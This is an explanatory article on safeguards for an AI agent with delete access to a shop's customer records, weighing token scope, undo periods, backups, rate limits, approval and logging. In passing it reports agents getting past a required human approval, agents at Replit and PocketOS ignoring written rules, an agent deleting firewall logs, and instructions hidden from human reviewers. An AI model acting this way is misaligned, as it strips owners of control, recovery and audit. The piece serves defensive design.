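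| Safeguard | Who has the information | Who can enforce it | Cost to legitimate automation | Can one side supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token scope | The shop and the developer know what the task needs | The service | Setup time; a job fails if the scope is too narrow | No |
| Undo period | The shop knows how soon it would notice a loss | The service | Extra storage; slower permanent erasure | Yes, the service |
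| Separate backups | The shop knows how much recent data it can afford to lose | Whoever keeps the copies out of the agent's reach | Storage and practice restores; no delay to the job | Yes, either side |
| Spending or rate limits | The shop knows its normal volume | The service | Large jobs take longer | The service can set a rough limit; a good one needs the shop's figure |
| Human approval | The shop knows which records should go; the service knows what a command would remove | The developer can pause its agent; the service can block other routes | The job waits for a person | No |
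| Task instructions | The shop | Nobody reliably, though the developer can turn some into fixed rules | A few minutes of the owner's time | Yes, the agent side, but without a guarantee |
| Logging | The developer knows the agent's steps; the service knows what changed | Each for its own records | Storage, and time to read the logs | No |

The shop and the service both have to act to limit the token's scope, because the shop can only choose from the scopes that the service offers. A suitable token would let the agent delete customer records but not invoices, backups or the database itself. That would limit the damage from a stray command but wouldn't prevent this mistake, because all 5,000 deletions are within the scope.

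The undo period is the most useful safeguard here, and the service can provide it without knowing anything about the shop. With a 48-hour period, the shop would have to notice the deletion almost immediately. If most of its customers order monthly, 30 days would give many of them time to find that their accounts are missing. The shop should be able to choose a longer period, and the agent's token should not allow the agent to shorten it. The service also needs a faster procedure for legally required erasures.

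Backups cover what the undo period misses, such as an agent that overwrites records instead of deleting them. But if the shop discovers the mistake after three days and restores the whole database, it will lose three days of orders. It needs to restore the 3,000 records individually and check whether the agent also cancelled subscriptions or told customers that their accounts are closed.

A limit of 500 deletions a day would spread the correct job over four days, which hardly matters for an annual clear-out. It would stop the mistaken job at 500 records on the first day, about 300 of them belonging to active customers. The service could set such a limit by default and let the owner raise it for a particular job, since a business that deletes thousands of temporary records every hour would need a much higher one. A daily spending limit works the same way for an agent that issues refunds, and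 it matters more because the business may not get the money back.

Approval depends heavily on what the person sees. Salesforce's *Safety and Guardrails* describes a sample agent that asks for confirmation before deleting a record and has a tool to count the other records the deletion would affect. That works for one record, but an owner asked to confirm 2,000 would soon stop reading. Approving the whole list once would be better, with a summary such as "5,000 customers, of whom 3,000 have ordered in the past three years". The owner would spot the error immediately. The service should produce the summary from its own data, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may describe all 5,000 simply as old records. Eykholt and colleagues found a similar weakness in one product they tested, where attackers could hide instructions in text so that the agent read them but the human reviewer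 did not see them.

A pause built into the agent is also not enough by itself. A member of the IMDA working group described an agent that found a way to put its change into production without the required approval from the head of engineering, who was off work. The approval is binding only if the service refuses the deletion until the owner confirms it through a login the agent can't use. The developer then has to make the agent wait for that confirmation instead of treating the refusal as a fault to work around.

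Better instructions would have been the easiest way to prevent the error. The owner could have written "customers with no order in the past three years" and added that the agent must not delete anyone with an open complaint. ASD's ACSC recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules of this kind, but the agents at Replit and PocketOS both disregarded written rules. A developer can enforce part of the instruction by having an ordinary database query list the customers with no recent orders, asking the owner to check the list, and then allowing the agent to delete only the records on it.

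The service and the developer both need to keep logs because neither log is complete. The service's log shows that a token deleted 5,000 records but not why. The developer's log shows how the agent interpreted "old" but may not show what the service removed. If the agent sent a task number with every command and the service stored it, the shop could match the two logs and find exactly which records to restore. The agent should not be able to change either log. ASD's ACSC describes an agent that, while installing updates, deletes a firewall's logs because a user asked it to tidy them up. Logs of an agent's reasoning can be very long and repetitive, so it may be reasonable to keep the full version for a few weeks and the list of commands for longer.

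The three safeguards that need both sides don't necessarily require a contract between the developer and the service. The service can publish its token scopes, its approval procedure and a field for task numbers, and any developer can then build an agent that uses them. The service has to act first, because a developer can't request a scope that doesn't exist. But it can only make developers request the narrowest scope or send a task number by refusing requests that don't comply, which would also block older scripts. The shop can put some pressure on developers by choosing an agent that supports these features, if it knows to ask about them.
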